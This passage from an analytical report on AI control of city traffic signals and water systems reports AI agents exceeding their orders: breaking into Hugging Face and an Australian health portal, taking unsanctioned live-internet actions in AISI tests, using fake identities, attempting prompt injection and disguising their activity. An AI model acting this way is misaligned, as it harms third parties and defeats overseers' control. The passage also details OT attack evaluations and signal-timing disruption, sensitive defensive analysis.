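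For the same thing to happen to city equipment, an agent would have to read text from outsiders and be able to send commands without human approval. No city in the first two sections has described such an agent. One could plausibly be used in an operations centre to read residents' complaints and adjust traffic signals in response. Anyone able to file a complaint could then try to control the signals by writing instructions in it, whereas conventional software would only store the complaint for someone to read.

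### Misconfiguration

An operator can also compromise an AI controller by accident. Suppose a utility tells its pump-scheduling software to minimise the cost of electricity but forgets to set a minimum level for the storage tank. The software may then follow its instructions correctly and still leave the tank almost empty every evening, because that is the cheapest schedule.

Bad settings can also disrupt ordinary controllers. The signals in Aharoni's simulation followed simple rules, and one badly chosen limit made trips more than nine times longer. An engineer can usually trace such a fault to the setting. But an AI that searches for the best way to meet its goal may arrive at a command nobody expected, and the engineer then has to work out which part of the goal led to it.

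Another problem with general-purpose agents is how they respond to impossible tasks. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, an online repository for AI models and datasets. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI's investigation traced the earliest relevant activity to 8 May, when a model in training received a spreadsheet task that referred to files stored online. The model had no internet access, so the task was impossible as written, though OpenAI had not intended this. The agent kept going and tried to use an internal system for software packages. A human employee would more likely have asked where the files were.

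The mistake can also be in the model's training. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI found evidence that it may have inadvertently reinforced some of the behaviour behind the incident. In one training run, agents increasingly learned to probe and exploit parts of their environment. A utility that bought a model that had learned this behaviour could be at risk even if it configured everything correctly.

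### Agents that exceed their orders

In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's agents acted out of scope, attacking the site without OpenAI's authorisation or direction from any outsider. Axios reports that OpenAI attributes the break-in to the agents' attempts to complete cybersecurity evaluations. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates advanced AI, examined the records independently, although OpenAI chose the period under review. METR describes agents that came across an unsanctioned "message board" and then joined the attack. OpenAI learned of the breach only a week later, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

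The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found similar behaviour in its evaluations that month. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models, in which agents had to solve a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet between 25 and 28 July. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

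In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project. It used fake online identities to press one of the project's maintainers to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. The agent also tried to plant instructions where other AI systems might read and follow them. A single agent therefore attempted both software tampering and prompt injection without an attacker directing it. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but says that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, more because people were vigilant than because of any technical barrier.

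AISI deliberately made the tests permissive by giving the agents open internet access and switching off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. OpenAI points out in its own account that nobody explicitly told the agents how they could and could not use the internet. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge by the intended route. That mistake explains only part of the behaviour, because some agents overstepped even with correct instructions.

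Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs, about one in five. That share is not a reliable general failure rate, because most of the actions belonged to one sustained effort, and later agents reused accounts that an earlier one had left behind. AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely such behaviour is in other settings. It also doesn't know when the agents understood that they were acting in the real world, or whether they thought the whole thing was a fictional test.

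The Australian incident is more troubling in one respect, because the agent's task, researching medical spending, had nothing to do with hacking. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents tabled in parliament. Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and took both public and non-public data. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models.

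BOL News' *OpenAI AI agent gains unauthorized access to Australian health portal* reports that the incident happened during a training exercise and that the portal held aggregated statistics, not individual patient records. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent reached personal information, deleted data or kept its access. The agent did create a small test file on the server, so it could write as well as read. That seems to have been harmless on a statistics server, but an agent that could write to control-room software would be far more dangerous.

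Nobody noticed the breach at the time. OpenAI had documented it by 12 August, after a review covering "billions" of evaluation and training runs. It emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal, on 10 September, almost twelve weeks after the breach, and the agency opened the email the next day. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised the delay and said investigators would also ask why the government's own systems missed the breach.

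### What carries over to pumps and signals

The agents in these incidents could write code and communicate with other systems, and AISI's could also create accounts. A narrow controller can do none of this. The one in the Cologne simulation could only pick one of eight phases every ten seconds, and Hwaseong's dosing model only produces a dose. Such a controller can choose badly, but it cannot look for another way into a system. The 2026 incidents are almost no evidence of how often it would fail.

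These tests matter for any general-purpose agent that a utility might place above its controllers. A sensible utility would not give that agent open internet access or switch off its safeguards, so the tests exaggerate the danger in those respects. But a working plant could be a harder setting than a test in other ways, because the agent would run for months, and sooner or later a broken sensor or an expired password would make one of its tasks impossible.

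There appears to be no publicly known case of a compromised AI causing physical damage through its authority over a city's signals, water or heating. Gemini moved real equipment, but in a demonstration the researchers had set up themselves. The false traffic reports affected only simulated vehicles. OpenAI's agents entered real computer systems, but no effect on physical equipment has been publicly reported.

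That record is only limited reassurance, because few AI systems have had this kind of authority and some have had it only briefly. The adaptive signals on Highway 68, for example, went live in May 2026. A case could also go unrecognised. Services Australia missed an intrusion into its own portal, and a utility that cannot explain its model's decisions might blame faulty equipment for a wrong dose or a stopped pump.

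### Sabotage and error

Suppose the pumps at a sewage station stop during a storm. An intruder may have sent the command, a false level reading may have misled a model that was working properly, or an engineer may have left out a limit. The water rises equally fast in each case, and operators don't need to know the cause for the first few minutes.

Once a controller has failed, it matters a great deal whether the cause was sabotage or error. A saboteur can choose the worst moment, try again if an attempt fails and falsify what the operators see. An error is unplanned, but it may well still appear at a bad moment, because storms and cold spells expose equipment to conditions that nobody tested. The repair also depends on the cause. Reinstalling the model removes tampering, but it doesn't fix a faulty gauge or block a stolen password. A utility that guesses wrong could restart the pumps and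 lose them again an hour later.

An agent that exceeds its orders doesn't clearly belong to either category. OpenAI says that in Australia its models "took actions we did not intend", which sounds like an error. But in AISI's tests, when people publicly challenged the malicious code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. An operator who treated such an event as an ordinary software fault might correct one setting and never look for the agent's other changes.

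## Whether AI makes industrial attacks easier

An attacker who wants to stop a city's pumps can use their own AI to find and misuse equipment that no AI controls, without taking over one the utility has installed. How much this would help depends on what limits attackers. Many people can break into an office network, but far fewer know how to misuse industrial equipment once they are inside.

### The protection of rare expertise

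Industrial equipment is hard for outsiders to understand, partly because every site is different. The same pump command may have a readable name on one PLC and only a number on another (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, *PLCBench*, 2026). An intruder also has to know which pump matters, how quickly the tank drains and how other controllers will respond. Markus Mueller of the security firm Nozomi Networks says attackers might once have needed to buy the devices or study technical manuals first (quoted in Sabin, *AI is supercharging hacks of everyday utilities*, 2026).

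AI could help people who already have this knowledge work faster, or it could supply the knowledge to people who don't. The second is more worrying for a city because there are many more such people. *Destructive Cyber Operations and Machine Learning*, from the Georgetown research group CSET, predicted that modelling an industrial process with machine learning would make good attackers better but would not help less sophisticated ones. It was written before language-model agents existed.

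There is some evidence that AI saves experts time. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, built tools that let Claude, Anthropic's language model, recreate attacks on a model of a water treatment plant. According to Anthropic, the laboratory estimated that this took three hours instead of several weeks. But specialists had built the tools and chosen the attacks, so we can't infer from this result what a beginner could do with Claude.

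By August 2026, some people in the industry expected the knowledge needed for such attacks to spread. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) reports a warning from the security company Kaspersky that industrial firms are putting their technical problems to public AI models, and that attackers will eventually benefit from the knowledge that builds up in those models. This prediction would come true only if AI companies trained later models on those questions. Much of the useful information is already public. *Adaptive Dynamic Security for Operational Technology Against AI-Powered Attacks* (2026) points out that an AI can combine manuals, job adverts and procurement notices into a profile of a plant before any break-in. The article argues that AI makes familiar attacks on OT quicker and less demanding but doesn't create new kinds.

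### The Monterrey intrusion

The best real case is a break-in at the water and drainage utility that serves Monterrey, Mexico. An unknown attacker entered the utility's office network in January 2026, during a wider campaign against Mexican government organisations. Gambit Security, a research firm, later recovered a large collection of material from the campaign. Dragos analysed more than 350 items, most of them malicious scripts that an AI had written. Its report, *AI in the Breach*, states that Claude did most of the technical work, while OpenAI's GPT models processed the data the attacker had collected.

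The attacker told Claude to survey the utility's internal network but did not ask it to look for industrial equipment. Claude still singled out a server whose software connected the office network to the industrial systems and could be used to monitor and control those systems. It rated the server as an important target, researched it and tried to log in, but failed. Dragos found no evidence that the attacker reached the utility's industrial systems.

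Dragos saw no sign that the attacker knew much about industrial systems, so Claude supplied some of the missing expertise. It identified the server within hours of getting into the office network, which Dragos says would normally take a person considerably longer. That comparison is based on the firm's experience, since no one tested a human intruder on the same network. WaterISAC's *AI-Assisted Water Utility Intrusion Underscores Growing OT Exposure Risk* (2026), a note from the US water sector's security information centre, concludes that AI lets more people target OT.

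However, this expertise was fairly modest. Recognising control software on a network is much easier than knowing what to do with a pumping station, and the attacker never needed the harder kind of knowledge because they couldn't get past a login.

Although prevention worked in Monterrey, Dragos argues that preventive measures will become less effective on their own as models improve, and that utilities also need to monitor their industrial networks. That may be right in the long run. Dragos sells such monitoring, which is a better reason to doubt its advice than its findings, because the findings could have been more alarming. It reports no new industrial capability and says it has not observed attackers using autonomous AI to disrupt infrastructure.

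### Plans that nobody carried out

Several groups have tested how far an AI could get with no barrier like that login in its way. Their results are easy to confuse because each measured a different achievement. *Closing the Applied Cybersecurity Gap in Critical Infrastructure* (2026), a framework for assessing water systems, separates breaking in, being able to reach the industrial equipment, and affecting the physical process. A written plan comes before all three, and an attacker who achieves the first two can still fail at the last.

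In October 2026, the cybersecurity company Frenos gave ten AI models information about possible targets and asked them to plan the steps needed to reach a given objective. Three of the models produced successful plans in roughly 90% of attempts, according to Sabin (2026), in *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems*. Three others that Frenos also considered frontier models succeeded in only 17.9% to 31.9% of attempts.

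The company reports 16,980 tests, most of them small. Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts* lists 13,884 individual decisions, 2,520 attempts at a complete plan and 576 simulated runs. The 90% figure therefore comes from a minority of the tests, and from three of the ten models.

Frenos also admits that the models sometimes left out critical steps or assumed access they did not have. A missing step can make a real attack fail, and a plan that assumes the attacker can already log in would have been no use in Monterrey. The company says its research did not show AI finding targets or carrying out attacks without human direction.

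The scores could also be too low. Harry Thomas, one of the company's founders, says the researchers guided the models with a fairly simple setup, and that a better one might have helped the models. Frenos has not named the models, which makes the results hard for outsiders to check. It is also unclear whether the weaker models lacked the skill or refused to help.

### Attacks in simulated networks

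AISI tests whether a model can carry out an attack from beginning to end on cyber ranges, simulated networks that experts build with weaknesses for the model to find. One of them, Cooling Tower, represents a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*.

In April 2026, AISI reported that Anthropic's Mythos Preview could not complete the Cooling Tower range. The model got stuck on the ordinary IT parts of the network, so AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* warns that the failure doesn't necessarily show that it is bad at attacking OT. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 failed for the same reason. In May, AISI tested a later version of Mythos Preview, which became the first model to complete the range, succeeding in three of ten attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber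 capability advancing?*

Three successes in ten attempts show that a model can complete the range, but they give only a rough idea of how often. The industrial part can't have been insurmountable, at least for this model. On the other range, a simulated company network with 32 steps, the success rate rose from three in ten to six in ten between the two checkpoints.

Both ranges are easier than a real utility in some important ways. The model starts with network access, nobody is defending the network, and the model loses nothing by setting off alarms. In July 2026 AISI reported finding cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations, so any single score should be read with some caution. But AISI also capped how much text the models could process in each attempt, and expects they would do better with a higher cap.

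### A laboratory with real equipment

Booz Allen Hamilton, a US consulting and defence contractor, went further by using real machines. At its laboratory in Chantilly, Virginia, it built an isolated mock factory with hundreds of devices, including working controllers, a motor drive and a robotic arm. It gave the AI models the network's boundaries but no engineering documents. The models met all eight of Booz Allen's objectives, according to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set*. In the last test, a model found the robotic arm, took control of it and moved it.

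In one run, a model took just over 16 minutes to get from breaching the outer perimeter to acting inside the control zone, the part of the network where the controllers sit. The figure has attracted a lot of attention and also appears in Townsend's (2026) summary in *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes*. It covers reaching the control zone, not damaging anything. The models had to wait for a person's approval before any physical action. A saboteur would simply approve, so this rule protected the laboratory but is little evidence of what the models could have done without it.

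Lack of expertise looks like a weak barrier here. The models worked out how unfamiliar equipment fitted together and often found another route when something blocked them. In one test, a model changed the wrong version of the operators' display, noticed that nothing had happened and corrected its mistake. According to Help Net Security, the models mostly did what a skilled engineer could have done, but a single run combined work that used to take several specialists and days.

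Some obstacles held, at least for a while. Firewalls and other security tools slowed the models down or flagged unusual activity. One controller initially rejected a stop command, and in one run a local setting prevented a motor from starting remotely. The controller's rejection and the local setting are particularly relevant to a city because they worked at the equipment itself, after the model had got through the network.

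Help Net Security does not report how many attempts the eight successes took, and a model that meets an objective once in twenty tries poses a different threat from one that meets it every time. The laboratory also represented a factory, and a network of water pipes may be easier or harder to misuse than a robotic arm.

Booz Allen has a commercial interest in the answer because it sells security services for industrial systems, and its *Cyber-Physical Defense Operations* page advertises the same laboratory. For a separate report on AI attackers, it tested 18 models and claimed that its defensive methods cut the attackers' success by more than 95%. ExecutiveBiz's *Booz Allen Report Finds AI Model Can Run Full Intrusion Unaided* mentions that result alongside a new product from the company. This doesn't make the laboratory test wrong, but Booz Allen chose the objectives, ran the test and announced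 the results itself. AISI has no such product to sell, and its May result points in the same direction.

### Making the damage last

An intruder who can move a machine once may still be unable to harm a city. A PLC keeps running its own control loop, so it may overwrite a false value with a correct one moments later. The intruder may also change a value that doesn't affect the process. Even a change that takes effect may have to last for some time to cause harm, since a large tank doesn't empty in a few seconds.

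Zhou and colleagues, at universities in China and Britain, measured this last stage directly. They connected four commercial PLCs to four simulated processes and gave AI agents from five model families a harmful objective. The agents had network access to the PLC and a description of the process, but had to work out how to communicate with the controller and which values mattered. An attack succeeded only if the simulated process stayed in the harmful condition for a set period. The researchers judged this from independent records, not the agents' claims.

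| How far the agent got | Runs (of 240) |
|---|---|
| Did not obtain a valid reading from the PLC | 98 |
| Obtained a reading, but changed nothing that the process depended on | 5 |
| Changed something the process depended on, but did not achieve the lasting effect | 62 |
| Achieved the lasting effect | 75 |

Counting every relevant change to the controller as a success would have given 137 successes, or 57% of the runs, but only 31% had lasting effects. The gap suggests how much a headline about an AI "taking control" of a PLC could overstate the physical danger.

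Still, a 31% success rate is high if the difficulty of attacking industrial systems is supposed to protect them. The agents succeeded at least once with every combination of PLC and process. The 240 runs took 118 hours, or about half an hour each, so an attacker who failed could try again the same afternoon. The most common cause of failure was difficulty communicating with the PLC at all. Among the agents that got past that stage, just over half achieved their objective.

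The agents did better when they could see more of the process. Among runs that made a relevant change, 44% of those with a limited view succeeded, compared with 64% of those with a fuller view. This gives a utility some reason to protect its live readings as well as its commands, although the readings may be hard to hide from an intruder who is already inside.

The processes were simplified simulations, and each agent began with the network access that the Monterrey attacker never obtained, which made the task easier than a real attack. The tests also excluded certain actions that a real attacker could take, which made it harder. The percentages therefore don't measure the chance of a successful attack on a particular city, but they show that some agents can supply much of the process knowledge that used to be scarce.

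None of these tests compared beginners with and without an AI on the same task, which would be the most direct way to measure how much expertise a model adds. The evidence that AI helps beginners is indirect. In the laboratory, the models did the work with little human help, and in Monterrey an attacker with no apparent industrial knowledge got as far as a login page.

### What the US agencies warned about

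In August 2026 the press began to report that attackers were already using AI against industrial controllers. TechRadar's *Hackers are using "evolved" capabilities in AI-generated malware* describes attackers using AI to hit US infrastructure "at an unprecedented scale". But Help Net Security wrote in its article on the Booz Allen test that nobody had publicly attributed any of the recent physical incidents to AI. Those incidents included attacks on US water utilities and the shutdown of a British power plant.

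In *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026), the NSA, the cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI, the Department of Energy and the Environmental Protection Agency warn that attackers are using AI-generated scripts, disguised as legitimate monitoring tools, for "reconnaissance and capability development" against PLCs in the United States. Water is among the sectors the attackers target most. The agencies think the attackers are probably preparing to disrupt infrastructure later.

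The advisory does not report that any of these scripts has stopped a pump, damaged equipment or cut off a service. It lists safety incidents and equipment damage among the possible consequences of unauthorised access. The agencies use "an active threat" to mean that someone is targeting the controllers. They do not name an attacker or say how many attacks there have been, so the advisory does not support TechRadar's phrase "unprecedented scale".

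But the agencies say that the attackers' scripts have both read and written data on controllers, possibly to test what they can do. Writing to a live controller is risky even as a test because, as Sabin points out, industrial systems can react badly to unexpected commands. The attackers may therefore be close to causing disruption, even if they are still preparing.

Sabin's August article discusses both the scripts and the July 2026 water attacks, and says that the scripts target a type of device that played a key role in those attacks. This is a reason to investigate a connection, but it doesn't establish that AI was involved. The lack of a public attribution doesn't rule it out either, because a script works the same way whether a person or an AI wrote it, and investigators rarely get to read an attacker's conversations with a chatbot. The public knows about Claude's role in Monterrey because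 Gambit recovered so much of the attacker's material.

The agencies also say that AI is "dramatically reducing" the expertise and time that attackers need to write working scripts. The agencies have access to intelligence that outsiders lack, but their advisory gives no measurement to support "dramatically". Attackers don't always need much expertise, and AI adds little when the equipment is easy to reach. Help Net Security's August article describes a group, believed by US officials to be linked to Iran, that has attacked PLCs in water systems and other facilities since at least March 2026 without needing to exploit a software flaw.

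### How quickly the capability could spread

The strongest models in these tests mostly come from companies that control access to them and can watch for misuse. That control is imperfect, since the Monterrey attacker used commercial models. Companies lose it once they release a model's weights, because anyone can then download, modify and run the model privately. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found in July 2026 that the leading open-weight models matched closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025.

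Frenos found a larger gap between open-weight models and the top three when it tested them on planning industrial attacks. The best foreign open-weight model it tested succeeded in 36.2% of attempts and the best American one in 5.2%, both far below the top three. The two studies measured different skills, and industrial knowledge might spread more slowly than general hacking skill. Alternatively, Frenos may have tested older models.

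If the gap of four to seven months also held for Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, an open-weight equivalent would appear between August and November. AISI cautions that its finding may not extend to Mythos Preview, which was a sudden jump in ability. Cost is unlikely to delay attackers for long. AISI estimates that a full attempt at one of its ranges cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus models and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although the DeepSeek model did not get as far.

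A few months is very little time for a water utility. Many operators are short of staff and money, and they can't freely test or upgrade equipment that has to keep running. Some of the controllers that a future open-weight model could help someone attack will probably be the ones in service today, with their settings unchanged.

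## What false commands can do to traffic signals

A compromised AI that controls a traffic signal can do a great deal of harm by changing how long each light lasts. It has much less power over which lights are green together, because a separate device in the roadside cabinet blocks dangerous combinations. A saboteur using the AI could therefore cause a traffic jam much more easily than a crash.

### Cycle, split and offset

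Three settings determine how a signal works with its neighbours, according to *Signal Timing on a Shoestring*, a guide from the US Federal Highway Administration. The cycle length is the time the lights take to serve every movement once. The split is each movement's share of that cycle, so a road with 45% of a 90-second cycle gets about 40 seconds of green. The offset is the time between the start of the cycle at one junction and at another. If cars take 20 seconds to drive between two junctions, an offset of about 20 seconds lets them arrive on green.

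Some signals repeat fixed timings, usually with different plans for different times of day. Others adjust the length of each green to the traffic, between a minimum and a maximum that engineers choose. An AI controller could change any of these values, and the lights would still look normal to a driver. A bad split, which is how green time is divided between roads, gives one road too little green. A bad offset, which is the delay between greens at neighbouring junctions, makes the same group of cars stop at junction after junction.

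Losing the offsets alone can disrupt a large area. *Implications of traffic signal cybersecurity on potential deliberate traffic disruptions* (Perrine, Levin and colleagues, 2019) describes a 2009 system failure in Montgomery County, Maryland, that left 750 signals without coordination for more than a day and severely disrupted thousands of commutes. The failure was accidental, so nobody had chosen the timings to do harm.

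### The conflict monitor

A conflict monitor, or malfunction management unit, blocks dangerous combinations of lights. *Green Lights Forever* (Ghena, Beyer and colleagues, 2014) explains how it works. Technicians wire the permitted combinations together on a circuit board, and the monitor compares the controller's output with that board. If the controller gives a green light to two movements that aren't wired together, the monitor overrides it and sets the junction flashing. It does the same when a yellow or red is too short. The lights flash until someone resets the equipment by hand.

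This is an interlock in the strict sense. The list of safe combinations is set by physical wiring, so an AI could rewrite every setting in the controller without adding a pair of conflicting greens to the list. A person could remove the protection, but only by opening the roadside cabinet at each junction.

Ghena and colleagues point out that a device like this needs a reliable way to detect an unsafe command. Conflicting greens are easy to detect because they are wrong at any hour. A two-minute red is harder to judge because it may be reasonable for an empty side street at night but far too long for the same street at five in the afternoon, and the monitor has no count of the cars waiting.

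The researchers tested these protections on a working network in Michigan, with the cooperation of the agency that ran its just under 100 signals. The network had unencrypted radio links and default passwords, and the team changed the lights at a real junction on command. The monitor prevented conflicting greens and short yellows, but it would still have allowed red in every direction, very short greens, or timings that left neighbouring junctions uncoordinated.

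An attacker could also remotely trigger the monitor to set a junction's signals flashing, but a technician had to travel to the junction to restore them. The attacker could therefore disable signals faster than the agency could repair them.

Flashing lights give drivers a rule to follow, unlike signals that go dark in a power cut. In Texas, TxDOT's *Traffic Signals Manual* requires signals to flash red in every direction after a malfunction, so everyone has to stop. The junction in the Michigan test flashed yellow on the main road and red on the side road. Either arrangement is safer than conflicting greens but may cause long queues on a busy road.

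The monitor doesn't remove every risk of a crash. Perrine and colleagues warn that drivers who have waited a long time at a red light may ignore it and enter crossing traffic. Pedestrians could also be at risk if someone shortened their crossing time, because the checks that Ghena and colleagues describe cover conflicting lights and short yellows or reds, but not crossing times.

How easily someone could change a signal's minimum or maximum green time depends on how they attack it. Huang, Wong and colleagues (2020), in *Impact Evaluation of Falsified Data Attacks on Connected Vehicle Based Traffic Signal Control*, assume that false vehicle data cannot change either limit. But anyone with access to the Michigan controllers could change both.

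The Michigan study is old and covered only one agency. The controller's manufacturer had already fixed one of the flaws in newer software, but its update notes didn't mention the fix, and the agency was still running an older version. When the researchers reported their findings, the manufacturer replied that it followed the accepted industry standard and that "it is that standard which does not include security".

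FHWA's *Cyber Security Advisory* (2014) told road agencies to replace default passwords, encrypt their wireless links, record network traffic and turn off unused services. It also acknowledged that safety now depended heavily on the conflict monitor. It does not show how many agencies followed the advice. Controllers were still a concern a decade later, when Florida's transport department (FDOT) sponsored a project from December 2023 to August 2025 to identify their vulnerabilities and develop security specifications.

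### How nine seconds can fill a street

Suppose 700 vehicles an hour arrive in one lane, and 1,800 an hour can get through while the light is green. If the light is green 45% of the time, the lane can handle 810 vehicles an hour (0.45 × 1,800), which is enough.

A false command reduces the green share to 35%. In a 90-second cycle, that is nine seconds less green, which many drivers wouldn't notice. Capacity falls to 630 vehicles an hour, and the queue grows by 70 vehicles an hour. If each vehicle takes up 7 metres, about 43 will fill the 300 metres back to the previous junction. The queue reaches that junction in about 37 minutes.

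The effect of a false command depends heavily on how busy the road is. Every row of the table below uses the same false command, and the original timing could have handled the traffic in each.

| Vehicles arriving per hour | Growth of the queue at 35% green | Time to fill 300 metres |
|---|---|---|
| 600 | None | Never |
| 650 | 20 vehicles an hour | About 2 hours 9 minutes |
| 700 | 70 vehicles an hour | About 37 minutes |
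| 750 | 120 vehicles an hour | About 21 minutes |
| 800 | 170 vehicles an hour | About 15 minutes |

A saboteur would choose rush hour, while an accidental error could enter the system on a quiet Sunday and have no visible effect until Monday morning. Limiting how far the AI may change a green time wouldn't necessarily help in either case. For example, a 15-second limit, like the one in Beijing's Haidian district, would permit a nine-second change.

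The example is simplified. It counts only the vehicles left over after each green, but about 11 more arrive during each red, so the tail of the queue would first reach the previous junction about ten minutes earlier. The space per vehicle also varies. *Detecting Data Spoofing in Connected Vehicle based Intelligent Traffic Signal Control*, by Shen, Wan and colleagues, gives a typical range of 6.0 to 9.6 metres, which would put the time between 27 and 43 minutes. Some drivers would also take another route, which would slow this queue's growth but might start a queue elsewhere.

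Correcting the timing doesn't clear the queue at once. With 45% green restored, the lane can carry 110 more vehicles an hour than arrive, so the 43 waiting vehicles take another 23 minutes to clear. The 37-minute false command therefore causes a queue that lasts an hour in total.

An ambulance could be caught in that queue. Many cities let emergency vehicles turn a signal green, but the 43 vehicles ahead would still take nearly a minute and a half to pass through the junction. The ambulance might get by sooner if drivers could pull aside. A green light would help little if the street beyond the junction were also full.

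### From one queue to a blocked district

Once the queue reaches the previous junction, it also delays people who weren't going to use the affected lane. Drivers there get a green light but have no space to move into, so part of the green time is wasted and the queue at that junction grows. If some drivers move forward anyway and stop in the middle, they block the cross street as well. The cross street's queue can then reach another junction, so the delays can spread even if none of these other signals received a false command.

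Perrine and colleagues simulated a more drastic disruption in downtown Austin, Texas, where 164 of the 546 junctions in their model had signals. They disabled signals and treated the junctions as four-way stops, which is roughly how drivers should treat flashing red in every direction. They had to disable 26 signals to raise total delay to 4.3 times its normal level when they started with the busiest junctions, but only seven when they chose signals to affect as many travellers as possible.

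One likely reason is that busy junctions often lie along the same road, so disabling another one mostly delays people who are already delayed. A saboteur who knew where people were travelling could therefore do as much damage by disabling about a quarter as many signals. An AI that coordinates a whole district might already have that information.

Perrine and colleagues call their study preliminary. Their model assumed that people would keep attempting their usual journeys and would not change route after setting off, so it probably overestimates the delay from a disruption lasting several days. Huang and colleagues also object that the study never explains how an attacker would disable the chosen signals. Ghena's team had described one way, but on a badly protected network in Michigan, and doing the same to 26 junctions in another city might be much harder. Perrine and colleagues expect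 that changing the timing plans would do less damage than disabling signals.

### Los Angeles, 2006

Changing the signals at a few well-chosen junctions can cause considerable disruption. In August 2006, during a labour dispute, two Los Angeles traffic engineers broke into the city's traffic control system and altered the signals at four junctions, including one near the airport. Automotive Fleet (2009), citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that they programmed extremely long red lights on the most congested approaches.

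Managers had expected trouble and had tried to stop engineers from changing the signals during the dispute. According to The Register (2007), prosecutors alleged that the two men got around this and prevented their colleagues from reversing the changes. The system took four days to return to normal. That is far longer than a queue needs to clear, so the lockout may have done as much harm as the altered timings.

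No accidents were reported. A security primer from the US National Academies notes that the congestion could have kept emergency vehicles from reaching their destinations, but gives no example of this. Both engineers pleaded guilty and received two years' probation.

Accounts differ on what the Los Angeles engineers did to the lights. iTnews' *Los Angeles engineers plead guilty to hacking traffic* says they shut the signals down, and Perrine and colleagues also describe the signals as disabled. The reports of long red lights are more specific and fit the traffic jams better. Long reds would also explain why the conflict monitors didn't stop the sabotage, since the monitors allow them.

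The engineers didn't need AI because they already knew which approaches were the most congested. Someone who hijacked an AI controller might learn this from its data, and could make smaller changes that were harder to spot than an extremely long red light. Ghena and colleagues argue that subtle mistiming across a city would look like poor traffic management. Bad timing can lose a city a lot of money even without sabotage. A Boston study they cite estimated that retiming 60 junctions in one district could save $1.2 million a year.

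### One car's false data

False sensor data can produce the same kind of bad timing with no access to the city's systems. *Exposing Congestion Attack on Emerging Connected Vehicle based Traffic Signal Control* (Chen, Yin and colleagues, 2018) studied a signal system sponsored by the US Department of Transportation. Vehicles report their position and speed by radio, and the system calculates from these reports how long each green light should last. It uses conventional optimisation, not a trained model, but it sets the lights without human approval, as an AI controller might.

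In tests at real junctions in Arizona and California, the system reduced total delay by 26.6%. In simulation, false data from a single vehicle increased total delay by up to 68.1%. At that maximum, total delay was 23.4% higher than without the system (0.734 × 1.681 = 1.234).

One vehicle had so much influence because the roadside computer was too slow to plan far ahead. It normally planned only two stages (groups of traffic movements), so a single late arrival could distort the whole plan. The researchers therefore also tested a version that planned five stages ahead. They modelled a real junction, using an hour of traffic they had filmed and counted there.

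| Share of vehicles sending reports | Extra delay when planning two stages | Extra delay when planning five stages |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 66.7% | 4.8% |
| 75% | 61.7% | 181.6% |
| 50% | 64.2% | 193.3% |
| 25% | 46.2% | 133.2% |

Planning further ahead almost solved the problem when every vehicle sent reports. When fewer vehicles sent them, it made the problem much worse, because the system had to estimate where the other vehicles were and the false data distorted the estimate. Chen and colleagues cite a forecast that it would take 25 to 30 years for 95% of vehicles to have the reporting equipment, so a city would have this weakness for a long time.

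The largest delays came from blocked lanes. In one run, the queue for left turns outgrew its short lane after about 19 minutes and blocked the lanes beside it. The system calculated that those lanes held a long queue, part of which didn't exist, and gave the left turn as little green time as possible, which kept the road blocked. The first blockage took ten minutes to clear, and another began within a minute. About 22% of the vehicles that arrived during the jam needed more than seven minutes for a trip that normally took half a minute.

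Chen's attacker knew exactly how the system worked. Huang and colleagues later tested the same system with an attacker who had to learn its behaviour by watching the traffic and the lights. Delay rose by 19% with one false vehicle at a time and by 23% with up to ten. These increases are smaller than Chen's, but the simulated junction and traffic also differed, so the attacker's lack of knowledge may not explain the whole difference. The attack still worked without inside knowledge, as it did in Saleh's simulation.

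Chen and colleagues recommended better algorithms for mixed traffic, faster roadside computers, and checks of vehicle reports against sensors that the city controls. Shen's team, which included Chen, later built a detector that performs a version of those checks. Cameras typically have a range of about 100 metres, while vehicle reports arrive from 300 metres or more. The detector compares reports from nearby vehicles with the sensor data, then uses models of normal driving to judge whether reports from further away are plausible.

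In simulation, the detector caught at least 95% of the attacks, with a false-alarm rate of 7% or less. Waiting a few seconds for more camera data made it more useful, and the delay mattered little because the congestion took about 18 minutes to build up. A false alarm does little harm if the controller ignores an honest driver's report for one cycle, but it would do more if the controller permanently blocked that driver's messages. There appears to be no public report of a city using the detector on live signals. It checks only the data going into the controller, so it would not catch an AI that received accurate reports and still sent bad timings.

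## What false commands can do to water systems

A mixture of storage tanks, float switches, overflow pipes and slow-moving valves protects water systems, rather than a single device like a traffic signal's conflict monitor. Much of this equipment works without a computer, so a compromised AI can't switch it off. But a small pumping station may have only one or two of these protections.

| Equipment | Wrong command | Possible harm | Protection at the site |
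|---|---|---|---|
| Supply pump | Stop | Low pressure, dirty water drawn into leaking pipes | Water stored in a tower, standby pump |
| Supply pump | Keep running | Overflowing tank, high pressure | Float switch that cuts the power, overflow pipe, relief valve |
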